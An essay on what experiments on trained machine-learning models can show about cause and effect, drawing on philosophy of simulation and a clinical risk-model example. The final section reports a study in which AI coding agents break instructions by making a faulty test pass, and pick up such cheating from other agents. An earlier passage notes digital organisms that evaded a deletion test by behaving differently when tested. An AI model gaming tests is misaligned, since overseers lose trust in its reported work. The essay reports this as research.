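# What Experiments on Machine-Learning Systems Can Show About Cause and Effect

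## What it means to experiment on a trained model

In an in-silico experiment, a researcher varies something inside a computer model and records how the model responds. Meteorologists and nuclear physicists took up computer simulation just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013). Their models were hand-built simulations, programs whose equations or rules the makers wrote to imitate a real process. Many researchers now experiment instead on trained models, in which a learning algorithm fits the program's behaviour to data without anyone writing the rules. The researcher changes an input or the training, sees a different output, and sometimes reports a cause. Critics and defenders of the practice disagree about what such a report can mean.

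Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will die, and one input records whether the patient is receiving a certain treatment. Someone changes that input from "no" to "yes", leaves everything else alone, and the predicted risk changes. This shows that the input affects the model's prediction, but not that the treatment affects the patient's risk of dying.

A model from New Zealand shows the trouble with treating a change in a model's prediction as the effect of making the same change in real life. The PREDICT equations, fitted to the primary-care records of more than 400,000 people, estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next five years. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the equations give a risk of 8% for one woman who smokes and takes no blood-pressure medication. Changing the medication input to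 "yes" raises the predicted risk to 11%.

Presumably no doctor would conclude that the pills cause heart disease. The more likely explanation, according to van Geloven and colleagues, is an earlier history of high blood pressure, which the equations leave out. That history led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the patients' risk. If the number had instead fallen from 11% to 8%, the same exercise would have seemed to show that the drug was useful, but that conclusion would have been no better supported than the conclusion that the pills cause heart disease.

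### Three claims from one pair of numbers

Someone could cite the 8% and the 11% as evidence for three different claims. The first is that this program's equations return a higher risk when the medication input is "yes". The second is that training equations of this kind on records of this kind produces models that behave this way. The third is that the medication raises patients' risk.

Two terms from the philosophy of experiment help to distinguish these claims. *Are computer simulations experiments?* (Beisbart, 2017) defines the object of an experiment as the system that the experimenter interferes with and observes. The target is the system that the conclusion is about. The two may be the same thing, or at least the same kind of thing, as when a physicist swings a pendulum to study gravity. They can also be quite different, and *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge,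 but no Experiments* (Arnold, 2011) gives the example of a ripple tank, where the object is water and the target is light. In the New Zealand case, the object is the program throughout, because nobody gave or withheld a pill, and only the target changes from claim to claim.

When a causal question is about the trained model itself, running the model can answer much of it. Many studies are reasonably limited to such questions. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes experiments that change one factor in an arithmetic problem and record whether a language model's answer changes and how much the probability of the correct answer shifts. Even then, a single comparison may not be enough, because any rewording can change a language model's output, as *Compared to What?* (2026) points out. A researcher who swaps the gender in a prompt also needs to know how much a meaningless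 edit would have changed the output.

A claim about training has to cover more than one model, because another sample of patients would have produced somewhat different equations. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a neural network that predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades, which they used to estimate how the expected mathematics grade varies with the grade in Portuguese. The estimate was fairly certain for pupils who scored between 8 and 17 out of 20 in Portuguese. Outside that range, the confidence bands were wide, and most of the uncertainty came from the particular model that training happened to produce.

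The experimenter can also intervene on the training, for instance by giving one example more weight, and ask how the finished model would differ. This question is ambiguous for a system whose behaviour affects the data it receives next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) separates it into two different experiments, one in which the experimenter replays the same later data to the altered learner, and one in which the later data can change in response.

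The claim about patients needs an argument beyond the run itself. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish auditing a model, which means distrusting it and checking it against some standard, from using it to learn about the world, which requires trusting it. In practice people slide from one to the other. Sperrin, Lin and colleagues say in *Causal interpretation of clinical prediction models* that users of medical prediction models commonly alter the inputs to show what an intervention would do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists sentences from published papers that treat an input's importance to the model as its importance to the phenomenon.

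*FADO* (2026) compares a standard score for how heavily a model relies on an input with the true effect of intervening on the corresponding variable. The two can differ in either direction. A consequence of the outcome can score highly because it helps prediction, even though changing it would not affect the outcome. A cause can score near zero if its whole effect passes through another input that the model already has.

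### Effects, and what hides them

An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine its value. In a randomised trial, for instance, researchers assign the drug at random, so a doctor's judgement of how ill each patient is doesn't affect who takes it.

A causal effect is the difference between the outcome that would follow if a variable took one value and the outcome that would follow if it took another. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. UC Davis' *A Definition of Causal Effect* gives the example of a patient named Zeus, who would die within five years if he had a heart transplant and survive if he did not. If *a* = 1 means a transplant, *a* = 0 means none, and *Y* = 1 means death, then Zeus's potential outcomes are *Y*(*a* = 1) = 1 and *Y*(*a* = 0) = 0. Because they differ, the transplant has an effect on him. The average causal effect in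 a population is the mean of *Y*(*a* = 1) minus the mean of *Y*(*a* = 0). Each potential outcome corresponds to a treatment that someone could in principle apply. Imbens and Rubin's *Causal Inference for Statistics, Social, and Biomedical Sciences* adopts the slogan "no causation without manipulation" to make this point.

Zeus either has the transplant or does not, so nobody ever sees both of his potential outcomes. With a program, the experimenter can see both by running the equations with "no" and then with "yes" for the same woman. The difference of three percentage points is the causal effect of the input on the output, with no estimation involved. This accounts for much of the appeal of experimenting on models, although the result is a fact only about the program.

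The only data on the patients are the PREDICT records, which are observational because they show what happened during ordinary care. A trial of the same medication would yield interventional data, which show what happens after someone intervenes. The difference matters because of confounders. A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, and it can create an association between them or hide one. Earlier high blood pressure is a confounder in the New Zealand records. It would do little to distort the results of a trial, because a coin toss would decide who got the medication, regardless of medical history.

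### Seeing and setting

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The bottom level, association, covers questions such as how likely heart disease is among women who take a medication. Pearl writes this as P(y|x), the probability of *y* given that we see *x*. The middle level, intervention, covers questions such as how likely heart disease would be if we put women on the medication. Pearl writes this as P(y|do(x)), where "do" means that somebody set *x*. The top level, counterfactuals, covers what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether a woman who took no medication and fell ill would have stayed well if she had taken it.

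Observing a variable at some value can give a different answer from setting it to that value, even when the data are plentiful. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, uses the example of what happens if a shop doubles a price. The shop's sales records may include times when the price was that high. But something, perhaps a shortage, made the price high then, and customers were reacting to those conditions as well as to the price. If the shop doubles the price under ordinary conditions, customers may behave quite differently.

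Pearl holds that no amount of passive observation will answer a question about intervention by itself. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved a formal version of this claim in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They showed that, for almost every possible system of causes, data from one level of Pearl's hierarchy leave questions at the higher levels open. Researchers can still infer causes from records if they add something to the data, such as partial knowledge of which variables affect which, but the conclusion is then only as reliable as that addition.

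When the experimenter switches the input to "yes", this overrides whatever value the patient's record held, so it is an intervention on the program in Pearl's full sense. Bareinboim and colleagues remark that anyone who has a system's mechanisms can work out any causal fact about it, by simulation if necessary, and the experimenter does have the program's mechanisms. But a model trained in the usual way on records approximates the outcome to expect given the inputs. Its output for "yes" therefore describes women with these characteristics who happened to be on medication, and its output for "no" describes similar women who happened not to be. The experimenter has intervened on the program but obtained an observational prediction about patients. Under some conditions the difference between the two outputs equals the effect of the treatment, and whether those conditions hold depends on how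 the training data arose.

### Three kinds of validity

The terms methodologists use to judge experiments apply to models with little change. Dannels (2018) defines internal validity as confidence that the supposed cause is responsible for the observed effect. In-silico experiments have very high internal validity. Only the medication input changed, so nothing else can explain the three points.

External validity is how far a conclusion carries over to other populations, settings and times. In the New Zealand case, the conclusion would have to carry over from a set of equations to human beings, which is a bigger step than the usual one between groups of patients.

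Construct validity concerns whether the things an experiment manipulates and measures match their names. Readers can easily overlook it when the inputs have plain English labels. The medication input in PREDICT groups people who had just started the pills with people who had taken them for years, so switching it to "no" does not correspond to any single act, such as stopping the medication tomorrow.

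The label on a model's input can mislead readers about how the model uses it. *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models* (2026) tests models that forecast an intensive-care patient's next measurements from earlier ones and from drug doses. The experimenters set the doses to zero and recorded how the forecasts changed. Two models responded clearly, which showed that their forecasts depended on the dose. But the forecasts moved in the direction expected of the drug in only 36% and 39% of the cases that had an expected direction. A third model, the Causal Transformer, reached 63%. Figures below 50% would be expected if the first two models used a high dose mainly as a sign that the patient was very ill. A low forecasting error would not have revealed this problem, because a sign of severity is also useful for forecasting.

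### From silicon to trained models

"In silico" is mock Latin for "in silicon", formed like *in vivo* (in a living organism) and *in vitro* (in glass). The earliest known use is Christopher Langton's, in the announcement of a September 1987 workshop on artificial life at Los Alamos. Two years later, also at Los Alamos, the mathematician Pedro Miramontes used the phrase for biological experiments that take place entirely in a computer. He was presenting a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules, as a model of how DNA and RNA evolve. In that early use, the phrase covered simulations of natural or laboratory processes that somebody had written down.

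An experimenter changes a value in a trained model, runs the program and reads the result, just as with a hand-built simulation. Biologists, for example, now fit models to data on how cells respond when something disturbs a gene, and then disturb genes in the model. But *Null importance* (2026) points out that a gene may be important to such a model's predictions without being an effective target for changing another gene's activity. The trained model's link from one gene to the other may be only a regularity in the data, whereas in a hand-built simulation it would have been someone's explicit hypothesis.

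### Hypothesis or evidence

Sceptics such as Arnold argue that a computer simulation can give no result that its premises do not already imply, and that only experiments and measurements on real systems bring in new empirical data. Arnold was writing about simulations in general, but the argument also applies to a trained model, whose premises are its training records and learning algorithm. Switching an input reveals what those premises already imply. If the records are observational, Pearl's point applies too: they do not settle what an intervention would do, "regardless of how big the data". The result is therefore evidence about the model. It may suggest a hypothesis about patients, perhaps a very good one, but that hypothesis must still be tested on patients.

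Defenders reply that this standard would rule out a good deal of ordinary science. Experimenters often work on a stand-in, as when they use a ripple tank to learn about waves other than those in water. They can learn about the target this way if the stand-in matches it in the respects that matter, which researchers can check. The philosophers Norton and Suppe, whom Beisbart quotes in order to disagree, called simulation "just another form of experimentation". Osimani and Poellinger (2020), in *A Protocol for Model Validation and Causal Inference from Computer Simulation*, make a more guarded case for hand-built simulations that their makers repeatedly correct against laboratory results. A trained model has a different advantage, since it summarizes observations of the real target, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them. If its inputs include the right variables, the change in its output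 when the treatment input is switched can equal the effect of the treatment. Defenders can also point to *Making predictions under interventions*, which used the same New Zealand cohort to compare several ways of estimating how a treatment would change a person's risk. Changing the treatment input in a non-causal model often gave results similar to those of the causal methods.

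## Whether a computer run is an experiment, and whether that matters

To judge an in-silico experiment, one should first identify what the researcher changed and what they then observed. With the New Zealand risk equations, someone changed an input to a program and read off a percentage. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about how to describe even such an apparently simple step. They mostly had hand-built simulations in mind, and some thought that the result's value as evidence depends on the description.

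The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two claims in this debate. The identity thesis is that computer simulations are literally experiments. The dependence thesis is that if they were experiments, that would be a reason to believe what they indicate about the world. In the weak version, this is one good reason among others, and in stronger versions it is the best or only reason. Holding both theses is appealing because we understand fairly well how experiments produce knowledge, so if a simulation is an experiment, its usefulness needs no separate explanation.

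People have compared computer runs to experiments since the first years of computing. John von Neumann, an early advocate of computers in physics, noted that physicists carried out many difficult experiments only to find facts they should have been able to derive from theory. When computers took over some of that work, people kept calling it experimenting. Winsberg (2003) remarks in *Simulated Experiments* that many simulations begin as attempts to apply a scientific theory. A trained model usually has no such theory behind it, so researchers need to recheck each argument about simulations before applying it to trained models.

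### Experimenting on the computer

According to Beisbart, a person experiments on a system only if she intervenes on it, observes it, and does both mainly to learn how it behaves and reacts. The last condition excludes a potter, who presses and watches the clay but whose main aim is to make a pot. All three conditions must hold of the same system, and it must be a real system that exists in space and time. In a computer run, the two plausible candidates for that system are the machine and the target.

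The philosopher Wendy Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that a simulation study is a material experiment in a straightforward sense, in which the scientist intervenes on a programmed digital computer. Part of her reason is practical. Hardware sometimes fails, and scientists often have to alter a simulation to run it on a different machine, so anyone who forgets that the computer is a physical thing will overlook some of the ways a result can go wrong.

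Beisbart replies that the scientist doesn't observe the computer. Suppose a simulation prints "1.2" as the surface temperature of a star in some unit. The scientist learns something about the simulated star, but she doesn't know which voltages in which part of the processor produced the figure, and she couldn't work it out from the printout. She may not even know which computer ran the simulation, if she submitted the job to a network that assigned it to a machine at random. It is odd to say that she has observed a computer she can't identify. The possibility of hardware faults doesn't make the run an experiment either, because we have the same worry when we store a file and reopen it later, which we don't call an experiment.

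This non-observation argument is less convincing for trained models. Beisbart's scientist wants to know about stars, but many people who run trained models want to know about the program itself, so its output is an observation of what they are studying. They don't need to know about voltages, any more than a psychologist needs to know which neurons fired. Beisbart could answer that a program is abstract, so intervening on it makes sense only as a metaphor. But a running program is not abstract, even if the researcher can't say where it is running, and she knows what she did to it. So Parker's view still seems to hold if the object of the experiment is the program rather than the chip.

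Accepting it doesn't commit anyone to very much, though, because the patients have not yet come into it.

### Experimenting on the target through the computer

A more ambitious version of the identity thesis holds that the scientist experiments on the target itself and uses the computer as an instrument. Norton and Suppe argued for this in a 2001 defence of atmospheric modelling. They said scientists can use a simulation to probe or detect real phenomena, much as they would use any other instrument, provided certain formal relations hold between the real system, a base model of it, and the computer that runs the algorithm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that hardly any simulations meet these conditions, because almost all idealise and approximate.

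Trained models are even further from meeting them. Nobody wrote down a base model of heart disease for the New Zealand equations to follow. The equations also calculate a five-year risk from a person's present characteristics in a single step, so nothing in the program could correspond, stage by stage, to the course of an illness.

Margaret Morrison argued that respected experiments already work like simulations, rather than that simulations reach the standard of experiments. In particle physics, a raw signal means nothing until physicists have interpreted it with models, adjusted parameters and compared values, as people also do with simulations. Ronald Giere replied that a pendulum measures gravity because it is in the Earth's gravitational field, whereas the models physicists use to correct its period don't interact with anything. He also thought that calling simulations "experiments"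 was dangerous because it could lead people to believe their models were better founded than they were.

Massimi and Bhimji (2015), in *Computer simulations and experiments*, used the search for the Higgs boson at ATLAS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, as a test case for this dispute. The particle decays at once into others, so physicists count collisions whose products have a given total mass and look for more of them than known processes would produce. They call the expected number the background, and they need a good estimate of it before they can announce a new particle. ATLAS had simulated more than ten billion collisions on over 100,000 computing cores, partly to estimate the background.

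The physicists' reliance on simulation depended on the kind of decay. When the Higgs boson decays into four leptons (the family of particles that includes the electron), real events are scarce, so the physicists took the background from simulation. They set the expected number of events for one part of the background from theory. For another part, they compared the simulation with real events that could not include a Higgs boson and scaled the simulated counts to match. When the Higgs decays into two photons, events are plentiful, so they could fit a curve to the real counts on either side of the suspected Higgs mass and use it to estimate the background in between, with simulation only as a check.

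Massimi and Bhimji conclude that the simulations did everything that critics such as Giere could reasonably ask of an experiment. The physicists calibrated them against data and used them both to track how the mass of the Higgs affects its decay products and to infer a new particle from a well-understood background. They add that physical contact is not enough for measurement. Someone who pushes a coffee cup across a table measures nothing unless she also has a model that relates the push to a force.

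The case shows that a simulation can be a working part of an experiment, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a simulation is an experiment on its own. The excess of events came from real collisions, and without them there would have been nothing to compare with the simulated background. Massimi and Bhimji decline to follow Morrison in saying that the discovery depended logically and causally on simulation. A trained model could play the same part in a study that also observed patients after treating them. But someone who only switches the model's medication input has something like the simulated background, with no real observations to compare it with.

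Beisbart grants that when scientists calibrate a simulation on data from its target, the outputs may contain empirical information about that target, but he still denies that the scientists observe it. A model trained on data from its target is a similar case, and his denial is surely right for the New Zealand model. An experiment requires somebody to observe the target after the intervention, and here every observation of a patient came before the intervention.

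### Results that the set-up already contains

Beisbart's most important argument about evidence concerns what he calls over-control. A result is over-controlled if the assumptions needed to carry out the study already imply it. Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. They had to assume a good deal about mirrors and light beams, but those assumptions did not imply what they would find. A programmer simulating their experiment would have to include an assumption about whether the Earth moves relative to the ether, and the output would follow from it.

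Scientists do run experiments on fluids whose equations they know. Beisbart argues that they could run the same experiments without knowing the equations, whereas a simulation can't run without them. Adding random numbers to the program doesn't make a simulation an experiment either, because scientists generally make sure that the random fluctuations are too small to affect the results they care about. A simulation alone therefore cannot refute the assumptions behind it, and someone has to compare its output with data from elsewhere to do so.

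Trained models are over-controlled too, since the program and the input fix the output, or only its probabilities if the program chooses outputs at random. But a trained model's assumptions come largely from records of the target, which may contradict what the scientist believes. Suppose a cardiologist thought that, in these records, people on blood-pressure medication had a lower risk than otherwise similar people who were not on it. The rise from 8% to 11% would count against this belief, but not against a belief that the medication protects people, because the records are only observational.

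On Beisbart's account, simulations look so much like experiments because they can model possible experiments and often do. Choosing the starting conditions stands in for intervening, reading the output for observing, and the program's behaviour for the target's reaction. A modelled experiment is not itself an experiment, but if it models the real one properly, it can show what that experiment would have shown.

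This is probably the most useful description for trained models, because the researcher then has to say which experiment the run is supposed to model. Switching the medication input models something closer to pulling a different woman's file than to giving a woman pills in a trial, although it looks like the latter.

### Whether the label adds to the evidence

Beisbart disagrees with Parker that every run is an experiment of some kind, but he argues that even if she were right, this wouldn't explain what simulations are worth. Suppose a mathematical genius could carry out any algorithm in a few milliseconds and made the same sorts of mistakes as a computer. Scientists could use her answers for everything they now use simulations for, and would have the same worries about them, even though her calculations about a star, say, would not be an experiment on the star or on her brain.

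Someone with a pocket calculator could work out the 8% and the 11% from the New Zealand equations, and the figures would be just as informative about patients as they are when a computer prints them. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert (2009) take a similar view of simulations in general, arguing that they can inform us about a target because of what their states mean, not because they run on a physical machine.

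That seems to refute the dependence thesis, at least in its stronger versions. It leaves the more practical question of whether real experiments are better evidence than computer runs, whatever we call the runs.

### Being made of the same stuff

Francesco Guala and Mary Morgan both thought experiments are better than simulations, for the same reason. In an economics experiment, the people in the laboratory are the same kind of thing as the people in the market outside. Guala called this a "deep, material" correspondence, in contrast to the "abstract, formal" one between a simulation and its target. Morgan wrote that "ontological equivalence provides epistemological power". This is supposed to let experimenters leave some things unexplained, because a sample made of the same stuff as the target should behave the same way even if nobody knows why.

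On this view, trained models will always be at a disadvantage, because no program is made of the same material as a patient. Training a language model on text that people wrote does not remove the disadvantage, since people are not made of text.

Emily Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, attacks the idea with an experiment that is clearly not a computer simulation. In 1988 Richard Lenski's group founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve in identical flasks. After 10,000 generations, the mutation rate in three of the populations had risen about a hundredfold. The biologists worked out how this had happened and suggested that the same thing might happen in disease-causing *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. That inference depends heavily on the biology that the flask populations share with the disease-causing bacteria.

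The same flasks also supported a different inference. In one population the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, grew by more than 25% over the next 100, and then stayed level for another 300. The biologists proposed that rare beneficial mutations had caused such jumps, and that these mutations might also explain sudden changes in the fossil record. That conclusion covers populations of any species, whatever the organisms are made of, as long as the environment is constant and beneficial mutations are rare. So we can use the same experiment to learn about one target because they share material, and about another because they share structure, and we can't tell which we are relying on just from knowing that it is an experiment.

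Parker had already argued that the object must resemble the target in the respects relevant to the question, which need not be material. Scientists can build small physical models of weather from real air and water, but some computer simulations are more reliable than any such experiment they can run. Useless material similarities are also easy to find. Roush (2017), in *The epistemic superiority of experiment to simulation*, points out that nobody studies petroleum to learn about mice, even though both consist largely of carbon and hydrogen.

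If Parke and Parker are right, as they seem to be, we can't dismiss a trained model merely because it is made of numbers. Parke accepts, however, that a physical sample is usually the better choice when we know little about the target. Her example of a simulation as good as an experiment is calculating how swapping one atom for another changes the bond angles in a familiar molecule, where chemists already know what matters. But people often turn to machine learning because they don't know what causes what, and in those cases her reasoning favours the physical sample.

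### The power to surprise

Morgan also argued that a simulation can surprise researchers, but only an experiment can confound them. An economist who builds a model knows what went into it, so she can in principle trace even a strange output back to her own assumptions. People in a laboratory, however, may do something that her whole theory cannot explain.

Parke doubts that the difference is so great. Modellers often don't know everything about their own programs, especially when a team wrote them, and even someone who knows the rules may not know what they will produce. In one study with Avida, a program in which pieces of self-copying code compete for computing time, researchers tried to stop the population from adapting by testing each new mutant in a separate environment and deleting those that had improved. But the population kept adapting, because variants had evolved that performed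 worse when they received the inputs used in the test, and so escaped deletion.

Parke allows that physical systems are better for uncovering one kind of surprise, an existing but unknown molecular mechanism. Barbara McClintock was studying the mottled colours of maize when she found that genes can move along a chromosome. No simulation of maize written at the time would have included this movement, because nobody knew about it.

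According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adrian Currie defended Morgan with two amendments. The first is that the surprise that matters comes from bringing theoretical knowledge into contact with the world. The second is that surprise is a quality of a result that makes it a genuine advance in knowledge, not a feeling, so a scientist's reaction doesn't show whether a result has it.

Morgan's original argument doesn't work for trained models. Nobody chose the rules inside them, and often nobody can trace an output back to its source, so they can confound their makers as thoroughly as any laboratory animal. Currie's version works better. The contact with the world happened when somebody collected the records, and a later run adds no more of it. The run may still reveal something in the records that nobody had noticed, which can be real progress. The 11% is a modest example, since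 it draws attention to which patients doctors put on medication. But a surprising result from a trained model may equally reflect only the program, and the surprise doesn't help anyone tell which.

### Where experiment keeps an advantage

Roush accepts much of this criticism but still defends the superiority of experiment for a narrower class of cases: definite questions about the actual world whose answers depend partly on something that nobody yet knows. Roush argues that if an experimenter and someone running a simulation start with the same background knowledge, equal skill and whatever equipment they need, the experimenter is always better placed to answer such a question.

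The main example is the work that led to the discovery of the atomic nucleus. Around 1909, Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden fired alpha particles at thin gold foil and recorded where they went. Physicists knew the mass and charge of an alpha particle, but not how the positive charge was distributed inside an atom, and the particles' paths depended on that distribution. Geiger and Marsden didn't need to know it because they were using real gold, and they found that some of the particles bounced almost straight back. Somebody simulating the experiment with the same knowledge would have had to program in a guess about the distribution, and the result would have followed from that guess. To do as well as the experimenters, the simulator would need to know more than they did, and in this sense simulation is "always one step behind".

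According to Roush, the experimenter has this advantage when the sample and the target belong to a kind whose members are alike in the unknown respect. Shared material does not provide it, since a rubber ball and a rubber tyre are made of the same stuff and behave very differently. Gold atoms belong to a kind whose members are alike in this way. Tyres of the same model do too, because the factory makes them alike, and for the same reason a test on one copy of a trained program can tell us about the other copies. Human beings in general may not be alike enough for a study of how the liver responds to a drug, and the researchers may need a narrower group, such as men aged 40 to 55 with hepatitis.

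Roush agrees that a simulation can be just as good as an experiment when no relevant unknowns remain. A simulation can also be the only practical choice, since nobody can experiment on a black hole. Simulations of protein folding fall between these two cases. Researchers know a lot about the individual atoms but have to infer the combined forces, and they check their models against whatever laboratories can measure.

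This argument needs some adjustment for trained models. Roush's argument is about someone writing a simulation, who must build in an assumption about every unknown that affects the answer, but someone who trains a model need not do this. The records come from real patients who were subject to all the unknown causes, and the learning algorithm can pick up the effects of those causes even if no one understands them. A trained model may therefore predict well how many people of a given kind will develop heart disease under present care, even though much of the biology is unknown.

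Roush's argument applies almost unchanged to the question of what the pills do. Researchers who run a randomised trial don't have to know what the confounders are, but the person using the New Zealand equations must know them and have records of them. She therefore needs more knowledge than the experimenter to answer the same question, which is what Roush means by being a step behind.

### Getting from the object to the target

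Most of these philosophers accept that a laboratory experiment also needs an argument to connect it with the world outside. Experimenters often study one thing to learn about another. Ernest Rutherford, who interpreted the gold-foil results, wanted to know about all atoms, not just those in the foil, and someone who gives a drug to mice usually has people in mind. Nigel Gilbert and Klaus Troitzsch distinguished experiments from simulations by saying that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, but in cases like these that is false. Even Beisbart, who insists that the inference to a further target is not part of the experiment itself, agrees that scientists frequently make one. Reasoning from a trained model to something else is therefore not uniquely suspect, though the person doing it must supply an argument for the connection.

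Engineers and climate scientists usually divide the checking of a simulation into verification and validation. Verification means checking whether the computer has solved the model's equations correctly. The code must carry out the intended algorithm, and the algorithm's answers must be close to the true solutions, which can be tested, for instance, by dividing space and time into finer and finer steps and seeing whether the answers converge. Validation means judging whether the model represents the target well enough for its purpose, mainly by comparing its output with observations. Where observations of the whole system are scarce, scientists may test parts of the simulation against separate experiments.

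Winsberg objects that the two tasks can't be separated so neatly. Scientists rarely start with equations they know to be right. They choose equations that are a compromise between describing the target and keeping the computation manageable, and sometimes they choose them so that one error will cancel another. When such a simulation matches the data, the match supports the equations and the method of solution together, not each one separately.

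The division between verification and validation is even harder to maintain with a trained model. The learning algorithm arrived at the equations by adjusting them until they matched the data, so there were no prior equations about the target for the program to solve. Researchers can still verify the code and check whether retraining gives similar answers. Beyond that, confidence in the model depends almost entirely on validation, which for trained models usually means checking predictions on records not used in training. That is the wrong comparison for a claim about treatment, because accurate prediction under ordinary care doesn't establish what an intervention would do.

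In work from 2008, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parker complains that the evaluation of simulations often amounts to "little more than side-by-side comparison of simulation output and observational data". She suggests using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test instead. Scientists should ask whether the simulation would have been unlikely to give this result if the hypothesis were false. To answer that, they need a list of the errors that typically occur in this kind of work and a way to look for each one.

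If blood-pressure medication raises the risk of heart disease, the equations should return a higher risk when the input for medication is "yes", and they did. But the missing history of high blood pressure could easily have produced the same result even if the medication did not raise the risk. The hypothesis has therefore not passed a severe test, however accurate the equations are and however many patients they came from. A more severe test would be to choose a treatment whose effect is known from a randomised trial, switch the input for that treatment in patients like those in the trial, and see whether the predicted risk changes by the amount the trial found.

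## When the claim is about the machine-learning system itself

If the claim is only about how the New Zealand equations respond to the medication input, the researcher is experimenting on the same system the claim is about, so nobody needs a trial on patients to check it. Causal claims are strongest in this situation, whether or not one calls the run an experiment. When they are wrong, it is often because they cover more than the researcher changed. She may have trained one model and drawn a conclusion about a training method, or altered one part of a network and claimed to have found the mechanism.

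### Running it again

If a doctor gives a patient one treatment, waits, and then gives the other, the second measurement shows the effect of the whole sequence, so the two measurements don't reveal both potential outcomes. To compare the treatments fairly, the doctor must assume that the first has worn off and that nothing else relevant has changed.

A researcher can rerun a program from the same starting point with one thing changed. Suppose she has trained a network with one learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters, and wants to know how a smaller one would have changed its error on test data. She changes only the learning rate and trains again with the same data, code and random seed, which fixes the program's random choices, such as the parameters' starting values. The difference in test error is the effect of the learning rate on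 that run. If a program learns by trial and error, she can also save its state, try every available action from there, and see all the results.

A finished network is even simpler to experiment on. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a small network as a causal model in which the input and the intervention determine every internal value and the output. Chance enters only through the choice of inputs and interventions to test. Language models usually add some randomness when they choose words, so researchers run each version many times and compare rates.

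### Stating the effect and drawing the graph

Rerunning a program shows what a change did, but the researcher may have changed more than she meant to. *Simulation Experiments as a Causal Problem* (Stokes, Shrier and Steele, 2023) shows how this happened in a well-known textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. The textbook's experiment tested how the complexity of a true relationship affects a neural network's ability to learn it. It trained networks on artificial data from each of two formulas, a sum of S-shaped curves (sigmoids) and a product of bell-shaped ones (radial functions). The outcome was the network's squared error divided by the variance of the unpredictable noise in the data.

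The textbook's experiment fixed the ratio of signal to noise at 4 in both datasets, since the comparison would be unfair if one were noisier relative to its signal. But the sigmoid formula had two input variables and the radial formula had ten. Multiplying ten small numbers gives a minute signal, so the noise had to be minute too. When Stokes and colleagues recreated the experiment, the standard deviation of the noise was about 0.29 for the sigmoids and 0.0000029 for the radials. Dividing by the square of 0.0000029 makes even a tiny error look enormous.

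A causal graph makes the problem visible before anyone runs the program. Stokes and colleagues begin with the quantities that the experimenter sets directly, such as the sample size, the number of variables and the noise. They then draw arrows to whatever those quantities determine, ending at the outcome. Here, two of the paths are:

- number of variables → true formula → relative error
- number of variables → distribution of the inputs → relative error

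The number of variables is therefore a confounder, even though the experimenter chose it herself. The noise opens further paths of the same kind.

The researcher also has to write down the effect she is after. If *Y* is the relative error, *f* the formula and *s* the list of all the other settings, she wants

E[*Y* | do(*f* = radial), *s*] − E[*Y* | do(*f* = sigmoid), *s*],

where E means the average over repeated runs and *s* is the same in both terms. In the original experiment it was not the same. Stokes and colleagues repaired it by using two variables in both cases, shrinking the coefficients of the sigmoid formula until the signals matched, and giving both the same noise. The network still did worse on the radial data, and this time the formula was responsible.

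That is still an effect at one choice of *s*. When they varied the noise, the gap was large at low noise and disappeared at high noise. A researcher who tested only at high noise would have reported that the formula made no difference. To support a general claim about complexity, a researcher would have to average over a sensible range of settings, and Stokes and colleagues doubt that a research community would easily agree on that range.

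### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments on language models also run into the problem of changing two things at once. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. The experiments used 20,111 agents, each a session in which a language model could read files, write code and run tests. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

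Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a file of everyone's earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the file was still empty. The difference seems to come from a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Vaid tested the effects of the sentence and the team separately. Lone agents who read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

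The paper has better causal evidence than its most quotable figures. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, the rates were 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. The network figures, and apparently the team figures too, compare agents according to what their neighbours or teammates happened to do. If some problems tempt agents more than others, agents working on those problems are more likely both to see a cheat and to commit one. The problem certainly mattered in the networks, where cheating reached 30% within a few rounds on one problem, while all 3,055 agents followed the rule on another.

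Other experiments avoid this difficulty because Vaid decided what was in the file. In gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for most of the results, adding one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 44% to 96%. The rate rose from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. In another experiment, agents saw the same accepted cheat with or without a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The line reduced copying from 96% to 68%. These comparisons show that, for these models and problems, seeing an accepted cheat causes cheating, and that part of the effect depends on the cheat appearing to be approved.

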